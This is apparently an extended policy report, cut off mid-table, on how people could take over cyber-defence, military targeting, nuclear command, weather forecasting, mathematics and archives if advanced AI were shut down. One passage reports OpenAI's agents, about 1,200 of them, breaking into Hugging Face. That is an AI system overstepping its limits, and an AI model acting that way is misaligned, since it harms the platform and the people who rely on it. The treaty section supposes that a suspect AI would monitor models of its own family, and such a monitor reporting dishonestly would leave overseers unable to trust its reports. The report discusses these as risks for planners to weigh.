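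Inspectors can fill some gaps afterwards. They can reweigh a stock of plutonium, check whether anyone has broken a seal, and analyse stored recordings of an earthquake months later. It is much harder to reconstruct what a computer did last month if nobody kept a reliable record.

### A treaty that limits AI

That problem would be central to a treaty that restricts AI itself. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check. Inspectors could measure neutrons, for example, to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable test shows whether an advanced AI will make disastrous decisions. They therefore suggest research into limits on computing power, which inspectors might be able to measure. They also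 raise the possibility that each rival may be safer if the other keeps people in control of its weapons.

Monitoring such a treaty would produce huge amounts of data, including records from chips, electricity use and satellite images, so the parties might well use AI to sift it. The monitoring system might then run on one of a dangerous family of AI models that the parties had agreed to shut down. If they shut it down, they would lose their monitoring just when each most wanted to know whether the other had complied. If they left it running, they would be trusting a suspect AI to report on other models in its family.

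People could still do some of the checking. If a data centre should contain 100,000 chips and 1% are missing, inspectors who look for 300 of them, chosen at random, have a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing. At two minutes per chip, that takes ten hours. An electricity meter shows whether a supposedly idle site is using a lot of power. Analysts can look for undeclared sites in satellite photographs and power bills, though they would get through far fewer of these than an AI.

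People can't tell by hand whether 100,000 busy chips are training a banned model or running a permitted one. A treaty could set a simpler rule for when its AI monitoring fails, such as disconnecting the chips and sealing the racks until monitoring resumes, because inspectors can check seals themselves. But some of those chips may be running hospitals or power grids, so the parties would have to agree beforehand which sites could stay on, and station inspectors there.

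## Could people take over cyber-defence and military command?

Without AI, people could disconnect and rebuild computer systems after an attack, but they probably couldn't keep out attackers who still had AI. Military staff could still plan strikes and supply troops, though with fewer strikes and more waste, and they could cross oceans without satellite navigation. The US military lost the use of an AI model in 2026, but because of a contract dispute rather than a failure. Most of the other evidence comes from cyberattacks and older technology.

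### What defensive AI does

Cyber-defence begins with finding flaws in software before attackers do, and AI has become very good at this. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious flaws, according to *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS. Security researchers can still search by hand, but they cover far less code. Stopping the search for a week does little harm unless attackers find a flaw in that time.

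The next step is patching. AI can write and test a fix, and staff then decide when to install it. Without AI, they have to choose which flaws to fix first. About 40,000 new flaws became public in 2024, but CISA added fewer than 200 to its list of flaws that attackers were known to be using. A small team could have worked through that list. But the list may get much longer now that attackers can use AI, and it includes a flaw only after someone has exploited it.

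Machine-learning tools detect intrusions by looking for logins and network traffic that differ from the usual pattern. People can fall back on fixed rules, such as sending an alert when one account logs in from two countries within an hour, but a careful intruder can avoid triggering them.

Triage means deciding which alerts matter. Suppose an AI reviews 5,000 alerts a day and passes 100 to staff. If the AI stops, and a person needs ten minutes to check each alert, checking them all would take 833 hours, a day's work for about 104 people. Seven people could check the 300 alerts from the most important systems, but they would miss whatever happened on the others.

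Containment keeps an intruder from spreading. Automatic tools can cut off an infected computer in seconds. A person can do it by pulling out a cable, but a night worker who first has to wake a manager for permission may lose an hour. In the last step, recovery, AI helps trace what the intruder changed. People can avoid much of that tracing by wiping the machines and starting again.

### Attackers keep their AI

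A town needs the same amount of water after its waterworks loses its AI, but a company that loses its defensive AI may face more attacks than before. Attackers still have their own AI and may notice that the company is weaker. A safety shutdown could make this worse, because law-abiding companies would switch off their models while criminals who had downloaded one could keep using it.

In a joint statement on May 15, 2026, the FCA (Britain's financial regulator), the Bank of England and the Treasury warned that current frontier models can do more in cyber work than a skilled practitioner, and do it significantly faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) summarises their expectations of firms, which include being able to contain and respond to faster, more disruptive attacks. A firm whose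 backup consists of skilled practitioners would therefore be relying on people whom the regulators already consider less capable than the models.

Human defenders could also be heavily outnumbered. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. That would be 60 agents for each member of a 20-person security team. Not all of the agents joined the attack, so the count somewhat overstates the threat, but 20 people still couldn't follow what so many agents were doing.

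Some defenders have complained about losing access to AI. In *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*, Kelley (2026) reports that more than 30 people from industry and universities asked the US administration in June 2026 to free an Anthropic model, partly because of the need to patch network vulnerabilities.

### Disconnect, shrink and rebuild

Defenders control the network, which gives them one advantage that doesn't depend on speed. They can disconnect vital systems, as the Australian isolation guidance recommends. An outside attacker can then no longer send commands to those systems, though malicious software already inside may keep running.

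They can also shut down services to give attackers fewer targets. A city with 40 online services might close 35 and keep the five that handle benefits, emergencies and other urgent needs. Staff then have fewer systems to watch and patch, but residents have to phone or visit for everything else.

After that, staff can rebuild from clean copies. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to do this in June 2017, when the NotPetya malware, which involved no AI, wrecked its network. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said it had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. If a technician can reinstall 20 PCs a day, reinstalling the PCs alone in ten days would take 225 technicians.

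Maersk was also lucky. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, the malware had wiped the servers that controlled who could log in, and the only surviving copy was on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline. A company should keep an offline copy deliberately. Like the benefits agency with its payment lists, it should also keep older copies in case the latest is already corrupted.

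A human backup for cyber-defence can be useful even if people can't match the attackers' speed. Maersk's staff hadn't kept the attackers out, but they kept taking bookings and moving containers by hand, and Snabe put the drop in volume at only about 20%. The backup is therefore best judged by how much of the service continues, and it should first protect whatever the manual service needs, such as phones, printed records and hand controls.

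Disconnecting works less well for a service delivered over a network. A shipping company can load a vessel with its network down, but a cloud provider that disconnects can't serve its customers, so they need their own backups.

### Too few responders

Security staff were scarce before anyone planned for the loss of AI. ISC2, an association of security professionals, estimated in 2024 that the world had about 5.5 million of them and needed 4.8 million more. The second figure reflects what organisations say they need rather than jobs they are trying to fill, so the real shortage is probably smaller. AI may reduce the shortage by doing some of the work, but people would have to take that work back if the AI failed.

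Several governments have reserves of cyber-defence staff. In 2019 the US National Guard had about 3,900 people in 59 cyber units. If each incident needed 15 of them, they could handle 260 at once. That would have been enough for the hundred or so water utilities that attackers targeted in July 2026, but not for a failure that also affected banks, hospitals and city governments. Fewer are available in practice, because many are part-time soldiers with civilian jobs in cybersecurity, and calling them up takes them away from another organisation that is under attack.

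The Guard can still be very useful to a single city. In July 2025, St. Paul, Minnesota, shut down much of its network after a cyberattack, and the governor sent Guard specialists to help. The city then reset the passwords of about 3,500 employees in person. At ten minutes each, the resets would take about 580 hours. Most of this work requires only patience and an identity check, so a city could train ordinary staff to do it.

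The European Union pays private companies to be on call. Its Cybersecurity Reserve has a budget of €36 million over three years. At €1,500 a day each, that pays for the equivalent of about 36 full-time specialists. The companies may also depend on the same AI as the organisations they are meant to help.

Volunteers are cheaper. Estonia has had a volunteer cyber unit in its defence league since 2011. In the United States, about 350 people offered to help small water utilities through a project that grew out of the hacker conference DEF CON. The project began with a handful of utilities in four states, while the country has roughly 50,000 community water systems. Volunteers probably help most by preparing a utility before an attack, because a stranger who arrives during one first has to learn how the network fits together.

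### Planning a thousand strikes a day

The best-known military AI is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other data on one map. AI marks possible targets, and the system suggests which aircraft or weapon could strike them. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the think tank CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports 13,000 air strikes over 38 days, about 340 a day.

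A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If an officer needed two hours to collect the evidence on each, the first day's list would take 250 people working eight-hour shifts. Others would still have to choose the weapons and check for civilians nearby. Staff can prepare part of the list before a war starts, but they can't do this for targets that move.

It isn't clear how close people could get to this pace. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, and Craig Jones, who lectures on war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that strikes of this speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. However, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 Iraq invasion, which suggests that the military once managed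 nearly half of it without modern AI. Staff numbers may explain the difference. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched a 2003 targeting team of more than 2,000. These were only exercises, but a command that had cut its staff to match would be very short of people if Maven failed.

Intelligence would suffer first. Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a day of its images, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. Without AI, a military would have to choose what to look at. Checking 300 important sites for 15 minutes each would take 75 working hours a day. Ten analysts could manage that, but they would miss anything that happened elsewhere.

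Even those ten would need to have the images. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that before such technology people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In a ten-hour shift, that leaves 18 minutes for analysis. If the AI models fail but the shared map still works, people keep much of Maven's benefit, so it would make sense to design the map to run without the models.

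The older tools are disappearing, though. According to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* describes plans for a standard eight-hour training programme. Eight hours is hardly enough time to learn how to plan a campaign without the software, although it may be enough to learn how to use it.

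Logistics is easier to run by hand because soldiers use fairly predictable amounts of food, water and fuel. If 4,000 soldiers each need 15 litres of water a day, a planner can work out with a pencil that they need six 10,000-litre lorries. Spare parts are harder to predict, so people planning by hand usually send too much of everything. In the 1991 Gulf War, this got US troops what they needed, but at enormous expense. The military shipped about 40,000 containers to the region, and troops had to open more than half of them to find out what was inside.

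### Seven months to replace one model

Maven used Anthropic's Claude as its language model until the company and the Pentagon fell out over how it could be used. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, an official admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies' models lagged behind for specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

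At the end of that month, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider (Bloomberg, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). In mid-March, the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month just to start the transition (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September 10, and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). An appeals court upheld the blacklisting later that month (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). By October 5, about seven months after Hegseth's order, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools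 (BBC News Mundo, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

Installing the new model took very little of that time. A source close to Palantir described this step as simple in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. But Jeans and Stone of Reuters reported in March that Maven contained prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude. Every replacement also needed security approval, and users had to learn what mistakes the new model made. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

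These were good conditions for a replacement. Claude still worked during the handover, other companies wanted the contract, and the model only summarised information and had no connection to weapons. Michael said the transition had "been great" and that Maven's users preferred the new models, though Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic. After a sudden safety shutdown, people would have to do the work from the first day, perhaps for months, and the replacement model might have the same fault.

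Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake, and the Pentagon now has several suppliers. That is sensible protection against losing one supplier, but it would not help if all advanced AI were shut down.

### Learning to steer by the stars again

The US Navy has brought back celestial navigation, a manual skill it had given up. Its ships navigate by GPS, which isn't AI, but an enemy can jam GPS much as an attacker might disable an AI.

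To navigate by the stars, a sailor measures a star's height above the horizon with a sextant and notes the time. A printed almanac gives the place on Earth where that star was directly overhead at that moment. The measured angle gives the ship's distance from that place, so the ship is somewhere on a large circle around it. A second star gives a second circle, and the ship is at one of the two points where the circles cross, usually the one nearer its expected position. An error of one-sixtieth of a degree in the measured angle shifts the result by a nautical mile, as does a clock error of four seconds near the equator.

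A skilled navigator can use the stars to find a ship's position to within about 1.5 miles, an instructor told the Los Angeles Times (2015). That is accurate enough in the middle of an ocean but not in a harbour. Clouds can also hide the stars for days.

The Navy's officer training programme at universities stopped teaching celestial navigation in 2000, and the Naval Academy stopped in 2006 (Arneson, *Charting a New Course*, 2015). The fleet also ended its training in 2006, then resumed it for ship navigators in 2011 (KSL, *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*). When the Academy started teaching it again in 2015, students received three hours of instruction within another course.

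Three hours of training isn't enough to make someone a navigator, but it has since become much more serious. The Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* reports that ships crossing open ocean must now practise celestial navigation, and that the Navy lengthened its main course for navigators from five weeks to seven. The course also covers paper charts, radar and electronic systems. Its supervisor says crews brag about sailing 3,000 miles without GPS. This is the Navy's own publicity, but it suggests at least some crews can navigate without GPS again.

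The fleet went only five years without any training in celestial navigation, yet it was still expanding its courses 15 years after training resumed. It also had textbooks, almanacs and older sailors to learn from, and yachtsmen still bought sextants. Planners who forget how to run an air campaign by hand may have far less to learn from, because much of that knowledge is secret or was never written down.

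### Nuclear command

Nuclear command involves detecting an attack, deciding how to respond and getting the order to the forces. People can't replace the satellites and radars that detect missiles, but those sensors worked for decades with ordinary software, so a country that lost an AI that analyses their data could still be warned of an attack. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, which leaves no time to call in backup staff.

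People on duty have prevented at least one dangerous mistake. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system, which wasn't AI, reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would start with more. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Another officer might have decided differently, so relying on individual judgement alone is risky. A second set of sensors that doesn't share the first set's software would let the officer check a warning.

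In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such human oversight doesn't ensure that the people deciding would have reliable information if an AI that had been filtering it failed.

Britain has a backup that needs no computer. Each prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. This is possible because a hidden submarine can wait days before responding. A country whose weapons an enemy could destroy in a first strike has much stronger reasons to hurry.

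### Should people command more slowly?

Slower command gives people time to notice mistakes. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that militaries risk giving up human consideration for speed as AI tools become normal. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics of the campaign blame over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and unnecessary civilian deaths. If 2% of targets are wrong, a military makes 20 mistakes a day when it strikes 1,000 targets and two when it strikes 100. At the slower pace, planners can learn from the mistakes before they approve the next list of targets.

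Working slowly does not by itself make people accurate. Exhausted planners with incomplete data may get more than 2% wrong, and a slower campaign may prolong the war.

The strongest objection to having people take over is that an enemy may keep using its AI and act faster. In a hypothetical war, two countries start with 300 missile launchers each. The first still has its AI and can destroy 60 of the second's launchers a day, while the second relies on people and can destroy 20. After five days the second has none left and the first has 200. A country that switched off its AI alone would be taking a real risk, and it would be hard to confirm that its rival had done the same.

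A military can reduce its need for speed by hiding and spreading out its launchers, giving local commanders orders that remain valid if they lose contact with headquarters, and choosing fewer targets. The Arms Control Association counts 1,500 air-defence targets among the 13,000 targets that the US struck in Iran. At 100 a day, people could plan strikes on the air-defence targets in about two weeks. That would be too slow for a surprise attack but might be fast enough for a country defending itself, especially if its automatic air defences still worked.

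Practising at that pace would also make it easier to switch off an unsafe AI. In June 2026, the US Justice Department defended the gas turbines at a data centre run by Elon Musk's xAI against an environmental lawsuit. It argued that cutting the power would threaten national security because the AI supports military operations, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*. A government that depends on an AI in wartime would probably make the same argument against a safety shutdown, unless its commanders had shown they could manage without it.

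## Could people keep science, forecasting and stored knowledge usable?

Weather forecasters could manage fairly well without AI as long as their services keep running the older physics-based models. Mathematicians could keep using the results that AI proved in 2026, but they can't yet explain or extend many of them. None of the cases below is an AI failure. The AI works in the weather and mathematics cases, and the main case of lost know-how, which concerns a US warhead material, did not involve AI.

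A backup for knowledge has to preserve records, the ability to interpret them, and the coordination needed to make decisions with them. An organisation can lose any one of these and keep the other two.

| Field | Records | Interpretation | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Observations and past forecasts | Forecasters and the models they understand | Shared data formats, agreed rules for warnings |
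| Mathematics | Papers and computer-checked proofs | People who can explain why a proof works | Refereeing, textbooks |
| Disease outbreaks | Case reports | Epidemiologists who can tell an outbreak from chance | Common case definitions, someone who decides what to investigate |
| Specialised manufacturing | Recipes and test results | Staff who have made the product | A manager with the money and authority to restart production |

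### Two ways to forecast the weather

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity in each. It uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how these values change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. An AI model learns from decades of past weather what usually follows a given state of the atmosphere. It typically advances six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, compared with 1,440 for a physics model that uses ten-minute steps.

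People can't do the calculations of an AI weather model or a physics model by hand. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson spent about six weeks during the First World War calculating a six-hour change in the weather over a small part of Europe, and got a rise in air pressure far larger than the real one. He later guessed that it would take 64,000 people to calculate the world's weather as fast as it happened. A human backup for an AI forecast therefore means forecasters running a physics model on a computer.

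AI weather models are now generally more accurate than physics models. *HealDA* (2026) reports that several AI models beat the main physics forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) for most variables and forecast ranges. Newer AI models also beat ECMWF's ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points that shows how uncertain the outlook is. ECMWF runs a physics model and an AI model side by side in its daily operations.

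These comparisons are slightly imperfect because scientists often score forecasts against the same reconstruction of past weather used to train the AI. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) repeated some of its tests against ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather and found broadly similar results, though those estimates also contain errors.

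### Why the AI still needs the physics

That reconstruction is called ERA5. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes it as hourly estimates of the global atmosphere from 1940 to the present, about 750,000 snapshots, and notes that most AI weather models learn from it. ECMWF made ERA5 by combining historical observations with an earlier version of its physics model. A participant in the interview study *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (2026) called this "a model training a model". The AI can still outperform the physics model because the observations in ERA5 correct the physics model's estimates towards the real weather.

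Most AI models also need a physics model to tell them what the weather is like now. Weather stations, aircraft and satellites leave gaps and make errors, so forecasters blend their measurements with a recent forecast, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. Suppose the forecast for a town is 10°C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer shows 12°C with a typical error of 2 degrees. Each value gets a weight of one divided by the square of its error, so the best estimate is

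(10 × 1 + 12 × ¼) / (1 + ¼) = 10.4°C

ECMWF does a far more complicated version of this for the whole atmosphere. The result, called an analysis, is the starting point for the next forecast.

An AI weather model can make worse forecasts if the conditions it starts from differ even modestly from the data it learned from, according to *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*. Small errors may also grow as the model uses each forecast step to produce the next. If an error grew by 5% with every six-hour step, it would be about seven times as large after ten days.

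This dependence may not last. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype that learns only from observations and needs neither ERA5 nor an analysis. It uses the latest 30 hours of measurements and can produce a forecast within minutes of new ones arriving. So far it uses only some of the available observations, and its developers are still working out how to check the quality of observations in real time and handle changes in the observing system.

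### What weather services would lose with the older models

A weather service that retired its physics model today would lose the usual source of starting conditions for forecasts and the means to extend ERA5 as the climate changes. If it got both from another country, it would depend on that country keeping its physics model.

A forecasting service without a physics model would also lose a way to notice silent degradation in its AI model. If the AI forecasts a dry weekend and the physics model forecasts a flood, someone will look into it. With only the AI model, forecasters would not discover an error in that forecast until the weekend.

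People would also lose some scientific understanding. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) argues that AI models fail to represent how tiny disturbances grow, why the atmosphere can't run backwards, and how far ahead anyone can forecast. It attributes this to training data that leave out small-scale motion. This does little harm to forecasts of large weather systems a few days ahead, and even helps them, but it probably matters a great deal for long climate simulations.

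AI forecasts need so little computing power that a weather service may be tempted to give up its supercomputer. *Forecast-in-a-Box* (Remete, 2026) describes an ECMWF pilot that lets public institutions run AI forecasts on desktop-like machines. That would help a country that lost its link to a cloud supplier, though it would still need to obtain a fresh analysis of current weather conditions for most AI models. A service could also keep running a physics-based model with about an eighth of the computing by making its grid boxes twice as wide, which leaves a quarter as many boxes and allows time steps twice as long.

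Running an AI weather model alongside a physics model provides a good backup because the second model is already running when the first one fails, and forecasters use it every day. But ECMWF's prototype gets its observations from the same processing system as the physics model, so a fault there could stop both. Forecasters would then have to rely on radar, satellite pictures and phone calls to weather stations. With a ruler and a radar image, they could work out that a storm 120 kilometres away, approaching at 40 kilometres an hour, would arrive in three hours. That is enough time to clear a campsite but not to evacuate a city.

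### Proofs that nobody understands yet

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by AI. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years working towards one of the results. Her first impression of the AI's proof was that it read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics".

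The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed, followed in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's Claude model and released the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof a day later. The volunteers confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves exactly the statement in Lean's standard library, and that several independently written checkers accept it. They also relied on experts who had vetted the statement. That part still takes human understanding, because a perfectly checked proof is no use if it proves the wrong thing.

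None of these checks explains the proof. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the written version has about 60,000 pages. Someone who read ten pages every working day would finish in about 27 years. A team could divide up the pages, but its members would then have to explain their parts to one another. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

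People already understand some other AI proofs. In November, AI proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009, and experts have since worked through the argument. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that the result rules out very large quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions about random data. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes an independent test in which experts judged AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for correctness and clarity. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions.

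### Using a result without understanding it

A field can do quite a lot with a certified result. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and all of those now hold without the "if". In 1976, for example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that the hypothesis implies

|N(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / (8π)

for every x from 2,657 upwards, where N(x) is the number of primes up to x and li(x) is a standard estimate of it. Up to a trillion, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the formula guarantees that the estimate is wrong by less than 1.1 million. Anyone with a calculator can use this bound. The certificate would also survive the loss of AI, since Lean's checkers are ordinary software.

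People can't adapt the method to a related problem, because they don't know which steps depend on the details of the original. They also can't teach it or judge which open questions it could now help answer. If AI became unavailable, mathematicians would still have the theorem but might have to rediscover the ideas behind it.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can grasp, share and check without trusting anyone else. They are right that understanding is a large part of what mathematicians want, but "empty" seems too strong for a result that others can build on immediately. The lack of understanding is more dangerous outside mathematics. If an AI designs a drug or a bridge and nobody knows why it works, doctors and engineers have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to certify the design, and they may not know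 what to change when something goes wrong.

AI proofs may stay harder for people to understand than human ones. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) had AI prove propositions from Euclid's *Elements* and recorded which earlier results each proof used. The AI's proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled human proofs. Euclid's geometry is elementary, so the gap could be larger or smaller in modern research.

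Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, also worries about proofs that are too polished. In a human paper, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows the reader where the difficulty lies, and smooth AI prose can remove these clues. Tao argues that after someone has found and checked a proof, people still have to explain it clearly, referee and accept it, and finally work it into textbooks. These stages are slow and depend partly on unpaid volunteers.

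If each of OpenAI's 372 results needed 100 hours from each of two referees, the refereeing would take 74,400 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work for one person. Editors would have to choose what to read first, and could reasonably start with the results that most other work relies on. But somebody has to be in a position to make that choice for the whole field.

### Fogbank

Mathematicians write down nearly everything a proof needs, but people in most other technical fields leave a lot out. The US government discovered this with Fogbank, a secret material used in the W76 submarine-launched nuclear warhead, which it made in the 1980s and then stopped making. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided to make Fogbank again.

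GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that NNSA had kept few records of the manufacturing process, that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left, and that only a small pilot plant remained. NNSA allowed two years to relearn the process in a new factory, but the factory opened about a year late. In March 2007, staff discovered problems in the final batches. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was not ready until September 2008.

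The trouble cost $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million fixing production and $23 million developing a substitute material. The other $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises a 2009 article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which reported that staff had used historical records to reconstruct the process for making Fogbank. The new Fogbank was purer than the old and didn't work as intended, because an impurity in the original had been essential. If the original makers never knew that the impurity mattered, they could hardly have recorded that it did.

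Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that this kind of loss could affect nuclear weapons as a whole. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they use "tacit knowledge" for what people know but have not put into words, equations or diagrams. They argue that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense, and developing them again would partly mean inventing them again. In The Independent, they pointed out that physicists on the wartime bomb project had expected the design work to be easy. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory for that reason, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

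Others, including the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, argue that GAO's findings on Fogbank show a badly run programme rather than a lack of expertise. GAO does criticise the late factory, the underused pilot plant and the delay in looking for a substitute. Nukewatch's *Curating the Stockpile* says that the government only had to give the work some emphasis. NNSA announced that it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, about a year after it found the bad batches. People can also achieve a lot with documents alone. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes a secret 1960s experiment in which three young physicists with no weapons experience produced a credible design using only unclassified sources, though they never had to build it.

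The objection is largely correct for a country that can wait. Old records, a pilot plant and a determined effort recovered the process. But it took eight years from the decision to restart, and NNSA had warned in its review of an earlier warhead against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". Such a delay is tolerable for a warhead that already has working predecessors, but would not be for a vaccine needed during an epidemic.

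A laboratory run by AI might leave even less knowledge behind. People had once known how to make Fogbank, and some of them could in principle have come out of retirement. If an AI chose the ingredients, ran the machines and adjusted the process, there may never have been a person who knew how to do it.

### Watching for outbreaks by telephone

Health agencies can use AI to search news reports and medical records for signs of a new disease. People can do a smaller version of this with a telephone and a table of past cases. In a country with 200 districts, a clerk could call each one for six minutes a week to get the number of new cases, which would take 20 hours. If a district normally has 20 cases a week, the number will reach 30 or more by chance in about one week out of 45, so 30 is a sensible level for an alarm.

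Across 200 districts, that rule produces four or five false alarms a week. If each takes a day to investigate, one epidemiologist can handle them. With ten equally common diseases, there are about 44 false alarms a week, enough to occupy nine people. The agency then has to decide which alarms to ignore, and it can do that well only if the districts count cases the same way. A district that reports every cough can't be compared with one that reports only laboratory-confirmed infections.

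People can notice something new quickly. On December 30, 2019, the automated system HealthMap sent an alert about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China. Marjorie Pollack, an epidemiologist at the volunteer-run network ProMED, had started working on an alert about four hours earlier, after a contact emailed her. Her warning went out half an hour after HealthMap's but was more detailed, according to Associated Press' *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans? Not quite* (2020). This is only one case, and it depended on a person with good contacts who knew what to look for.

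The next job is to find out what doctors already know. In a careful literature review, two people separately judge each paper to catch mistakes. If a search finds 5,000 papers, reading the summaries at one minute each takes the pair a combined 167 hours. Reading 200 of the papers in full at half an hour each takes 200 hours, and copying the data from the best 40 at three hours each takes 240 hours. The total is about 600 hours, or nearly four weeks for a team of four.

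Real reviews take much longer, because teams have other work and journals are slow. Borah and colleagues (2017) found that 195 medical reviews took an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication. In an emergency, a health agency could use one reader per paper and accept more mistakes, which would cut the work to about 300 hours. A public list of who is reviewing what would also help teams avoid duplicating each other's work.

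### Which archives would stay readable?

In 1986, the BBC recorded a survey of British life on special laser discs to mark 900 years since the Domesday Book. Within about 16 years, hardly any working machines could read the discs, and specialists had to write software to rescue the contents. Anyone who knows medieval Latin can still read the original book.

A record's age therefore matters less than the equipment and skills needed to read it. AI search adds a new risk, because it works so well on disorganised files that an archive may stop paying people to label them.

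| Archive | Can people use it without AI? |
|---|---|
| Paper files with a catalogue | Yes, if they can reach the building |
| Text files with ordinary keyword search | Yes, if they can guess the right words |
| Scanned pages or recordings with no labels | Only by going through them one at a time |
| Files that only an AI's numerical index connects | Barely, unless someone kept names and dates |
| Facts that exist only inside a trained model | No |

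Labels make a large archive much faster to search by hand. Suppose an archive holds a million scanned pages and a person can glance at one every five seconds. Looking through all of them for one document would take about 1,400 hours. If someone had sorted the pages into batches of 500, labeled by office and year, looking through the right batch would take at most 42 minutes. Staff can have the AI write the labels while it still works, as long as they check a sample and store the list as plain text or on paper.

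## How can a standby workforce be kept ready, and what would it cost?

An organisation can keep some people doing the work by hand, train the staff who watch the AI, call up reserves from other jobs, or rely on written instructions. In the worked example below, a trained reserve costs less than a tenth as much as a full-time manual team, but takes two days to arrive. The evidence on practice and drills comes mostly from medicine, aviation and power grids, and none of it involves an AI failure.

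### Four ways to staff a backup

The times and costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Arrangement | Likely switchover time | Yearly cost | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily share: people do part of the work by hand every day | Minutes | High, because they draw full wages | Managers shrink the team or send it only easy cases |
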